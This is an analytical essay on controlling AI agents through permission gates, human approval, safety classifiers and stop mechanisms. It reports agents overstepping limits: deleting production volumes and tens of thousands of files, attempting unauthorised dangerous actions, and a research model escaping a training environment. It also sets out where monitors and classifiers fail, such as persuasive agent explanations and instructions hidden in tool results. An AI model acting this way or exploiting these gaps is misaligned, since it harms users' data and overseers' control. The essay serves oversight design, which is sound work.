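Fatmi claims that Faramesh blocked every attempt to bypass the gate. If so, no attempt ran without valid permission, and coverage should be exactly 1. But the paper reports 0.9993 for normal operation and 0.9987 with deliberate bypass attempts. Taken literally, the lower figure means that 13 of every 10,000 attempts led to an action without valid permission. Even the higher figure would mean about five unauthorised actions a minute at the gate's full speed.

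The test software probably counted attempts made without permission, whether or not they succeeded. Fatmi attributes the lower figure to test requests that never received permission, which fits this reading. If so, the gate may have blocked every bypass, as claimed, but the coverage figures would measure only how many bad requests the test contained.

The same paper also defines coverage as the share of actions with an outside effect that the gate evaluated first, but this doesn't resolve the problem. A blocked request has no outside effect and wouldn't count, so coverage should again be exactly 1. Publishing separate numbers for attempts without permission and for those that succeeded would settle the question.

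### How far to trust the results

The creators of all three designs ran their own tests. Fatmi works for a company in this business, as do Wu and colleagues. Wu and colleagues are careful about what they claim. Their prototype passed all 34 tests of individual decisions and all 15 tests of what happens to decisions and grants afterwards, such as expiry and altered documents. But it is a small Python program that handles one type of transfer and has never sent real money.

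The test with 32 simultaneous attempts, which the prototype passed, was also an easy one. The prototype keeps its grants in one computer's memory behind a lock that lets in one request at a time, so a second success would have meant a basic programming error. The test doesn't cover the harder cases, which are a crash between consuming a grant and sending the money, or several servers temporarily losing contact.

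The tests found one real disagreement between the program that makes decisions and the one that verifies them. They gave different reasons for refusing a transfer with an empty recipient field, and the team then corrected this. This is a good argument for having two programs, though these two share some code and come from the same team. Santos-Grueiro has released test materials that outsiders can run, as have Wu and colleagues.

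Finding no escapes in a few hundred actions also doesn't rule out rare failures. Even if all 266 actions in the repository test had been independent attempts to get something past the gate, the true failure rate could still be about 1% (the usual 95% upper limit is $3/266$). "Escape" here covers only actions that the gate's rules didn't authorise, so a harmful action that the rules mistakenly allow doesn't count.

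All three designs assume that no other path leads to the same effect and that the executor carries out exactly what the gate approved. If a fault in the payment software turns an approved $7,500 into $75,000, every check will still have passed. A company can check for both problems by comparing the gate's records with its bank statement. A payment with no matching grant probably took another path, and one with a different amount suggests a faulty executor. By then the money has left the account, and whether the company can get it back depends on the payment method.

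## Human approval and stop orders

The company's rules for the transfer to Alice required approval from a set number of people. The gate could check that the approval record was valid, but not whether anyone had read the details before clicking "Approve". People can also control an agent by interrupting it while it works or by stopping it completely. They need different information for each method and have a different amount of time to act.

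| Method | When the human acts | What the human needs to know | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Before the action, which waits for an answer | The exact action and its consequences | How long the action can wait, and how many requests one person can read |
| Interruption | While the agent is working | What the agent is doing and what it will do next | Whether anyone notices in time |
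| Halt | After an alarm | That something is wrong, and which jobs to stop | How long the stop takes to work |

Only approval makes the human part of the gate. An interruption usually comes after some actions have happened, so it has to satisfy the recovery-window inequality. A halt needs the least information, because staff can stop an agent before they know what went wrong. But it also stops legitimate work and can leave a task unfinished, for example with a customer's flight booked but not the hotel.

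### What an approver has to see

If Railway had asked someone at PocketOS to approve the deletion, and the agent had written the request, it might have read "Delete the old staging volume?", because the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A sensible person could easily have said yes. Showing the raw command wouldn't have helped much if it identified the volume only by a code. The approver needed to know that the volume held production data, that its backups would be deleted with it, and that deletions through the API had no recovery window. Those facts were in Railway's systems and documentation, so the request should have come from software that could look them up.

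An agent's summary can also be accurate but omit the consequence that matters. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's digital regulator, describes how Tencent's coding agent explains complicated commands in plain language. In its example, a command saves a copy of a database in a file named after the day's date, and the agent tells the user that the original database won't change. That is true, but the command would also overwrite any copy made earlier that day. If the database were damaged at noon, running the command in the afternoon would replace a good copy from the morning with a damaged one.

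IMDA recommends that approval requests be short, state the risk and leave out long logs. For a refund, software could fill in a fixed template: "Refund $90 to the card used for order 1182. This customer has already received $450 today." The second sentence would probably help the approver more than a page of the agent's reasoning, which IMDA warns may not faithfully explain what the agent did. For a plan, letting the human edit the text may be more useful than offering only "approve" and "reject".

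The action that runs also has to be the one shown to the approver. A grant tied to the action's fingerprint ensures this, as long as the software builds the display from the same standard form it used to compute the fingerprint.

### How people supervise Claude Code

In Anthropic's February 2026 study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common with experience, from 5% of turns among users with about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

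On Anthropic's public API, humans appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, as are Anthropic's other figures on human involvement.

Anthropic interprets this as a shift to better-targeted supervision. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong. Approving every step also becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them.

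The less comfortable explanation is that people stop checking because the agent is usually right. The reasons for interruptions fit this explanation at least as well. The most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five published reasons is that Claude was about to do something harmful, although some corrections may have prevented harm. Users evidently watch whether the work is going well, which is different from watching for dangerous commands.

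The interruption rate is also hard to interpret because it is measured per turn. An agent that doesn't pause for approval may do more in each turn, so a higher rate could still mean fewer interruptions per action. And people who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start. Deciding between the two readings requires knowing how many dangerous actions users missed, which can't be learned from click records.

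Claude Code also stops by itself to ask questions, and does so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These pauses help only when the agent recognises that it is unsure.

### Approval fatigue

By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Even a perfectly careful user would approve nearly everything if nearly everything was harmless, so this rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of Claude's plans. They may read plans more closely, or have more opinions about plans than about single commands.

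Many users had also found ways to see fewer prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

Anthropic then directly tested people's attention to permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. An automatic classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

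The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. If a tester had also reviewed every command the classifier allowed, the number blocked would therefore have risen from 937 to 943.

Testers also became less attentive during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though part of the drop could be because people who clicked quickly were more likely than careful readers to reach 50 prompts.

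People probably do somewhat better than the experiment suggests. The testers had no project of their own at risk, and someone who expects a test environment may not care what a command deletes. Anthropic was also testing its own product while preparing to make it the default. Still, even if owners of real data caught three times as many such commands, they would miss more than half.

Data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. A model graded the harm, and because users had chosen their own mode, the two groups may have been doing different work.

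### Letting a classifier approve

In August 2026, Anthropic made this classifier the default approver for Claude Code on its individual and team plans, under the name "auto mode". According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading files and editing files inside the project need no approval. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. Its fast first stage outputs only yes or no and is deliberately set to flag too many actions. A slower second stage reviews the flagged actions.

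The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, because persuasive explanations could lead it to a bad decision. It doesn't read tool results either, because an attacker could hide instructions in them. When Anthropic tried including both explanations and tool results, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Human approvers might also make better decisions without seeing the agent's arguments, though nobody seems to have tested this.

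Without the results, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. This matters if, for example, a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a particular job.

An early version of the full process blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried a dangerous action the user hadn't authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The first stage alone missed 6.6%, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, which would soon have driven users to switch it off.

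In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user had asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Fixing this requires a clearer record of what the user agreed to, not a better model of what is dangerous. The final checks by Wu and colleagues also depend on such a record.

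When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Cursor has a similar system, which blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of chats.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, although people in one experiment caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. The advice makes sense only if such reviews are rare enough for people to take them seriously.

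### How much happens before a halt

According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, a developer reported in September 2026 that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. That is about 468 files a second, but the numbers are uncertain because the developer has since deleted the Reddit post describing the incident.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system, announced in November 2026, that can stop any model job on the company's research computers. The model's output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the delay occurs because software checks a job's permission whenever the job requests more output, but may reuse an earlier answer for a short time. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with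 it, the software fails closed, refusing all requests.

The number of actions that fit into a delay is

$$N = r \times t,$$

where $r$ is the number of actions per second and $t$ is the delay in seconds. At 468 files a second, 35 seconds is enough to delete about 16,400 files, a third of the developer's total. Control Room doesn't cover Claude Code on a developer's computer, so this shows only the scale of the problem. The table adds a slower agent that makes one tool call every five seconds.

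| Delay | Tool calls by the slower agent | Files deleted at 468 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds, for a user who is watching | 2 | 4,700 |
| 35 seconds, OpenAI's limit | 7 | 16,400 |
| 18 minutes, until someone acknowledges an alert | 216 | All 48,218 |
| 2 hours 48 minutes, until someone stops the job by hand | About 2,000 | All 48,218 |

The last two delays come from a real failure at OpenAI on 20 September 2026, when a research model escaped a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a human acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. The difference between a 35-second stop and a five-second one matters little compared with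 that delay.

Later that month, OpenAI proposed that a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, according to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). This is a sensible rule for alerts that arrive in the middle of the night. It probably wouldn't have helped on 20 September, because someone acknowledged the alert quickly. A safer default would be to pause the run first and let a human decide whether to resume it.

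OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers the period from training to public release. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, training now runs without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. Stopping the job without waiting for a human decision saves more time than a faster switch would.

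Stopping a model's output doesn't stop what the model has already started. If the agent had launched a script that deleted the files one after another, the script would have kept running after the model stopped. So a stop order also has to end running programs and withdraw the agent's credentials. Even then, requests that a remote service has already accepted may still run.

### Legal requirements

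Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

That last condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because abruptly stopping a robot or an agent halfway through a task can itself cause harm.

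Article 14 doesn't generally require a human to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use. An agent that screens job applicants generally does, while the shop's refund agent probably doesn't.

These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

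Singapore's framework is more specific about agents but isn't binding. The government launched it on 22 January 2026, as Conventus Law reports, and IMDA published an expanded version in May. The framework advises organisations to define checkpoints that need human approval. These include irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments, and unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database unrelated to its job. If the approver is unreachable, or no approval policy exists for a new kind of action, the default should be to refuse.

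IMDA also wants organisations to check whether their approvers are paying attention, by tracking how often they reject or change an action and how quickly they answer. A low rejection rate could mean rubber-stamping, but it could also mean that the agent proposes few bad actions. Anthropic's experiment suggests a better test, in which a company occasionally shows its approvers a dangerous request that can't run and counts how many refuse it.

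### Where approval can work

Human approval suits actions that are rare, can wait, and make sense to the reviewer. Making a large payment to a new supplier and deleting a production database both meet these conditions. If an agent makes 1,000 tool calls a day and a careful review takes 30 seconds, reviewing every call would take more than eight hours. Reviewing only the irreversible calls would take four minutes if they made up 0.8% of the total, as in Anthropic's sample.

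When people review only some calls, choosing which ones to show them is the important step, and software has to do it. AWS's peer review for production access is selective in this way, covering one dangerous area but not routine work. People also seem more useful earlier, when they can read a plan and object to its purpose. An automatic check can then compare each action with what they approved.

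Human approval can't work when the danger develops faster than a person can read the request. Only an automatic check is fast enough when a petrol tank is about to overflow or a car is about to hit a pedestrian. Software actions issued in rapid succession also need automatic checks, even if each one could wait, because nobody can answer 468 prompts a second.

A gate can handle those by counting. If it had allowed the agent to delete 100 files and then held the rest for approval, it would have stepped in after about 0.2 seconds, and the developer would have lost 100 files instead of 48,218. The remaining deletions would have waited even if the developer had taken an hour to read the single approval request. The gate would have to count files rather than tool calls, because one command can delete an entire folder.
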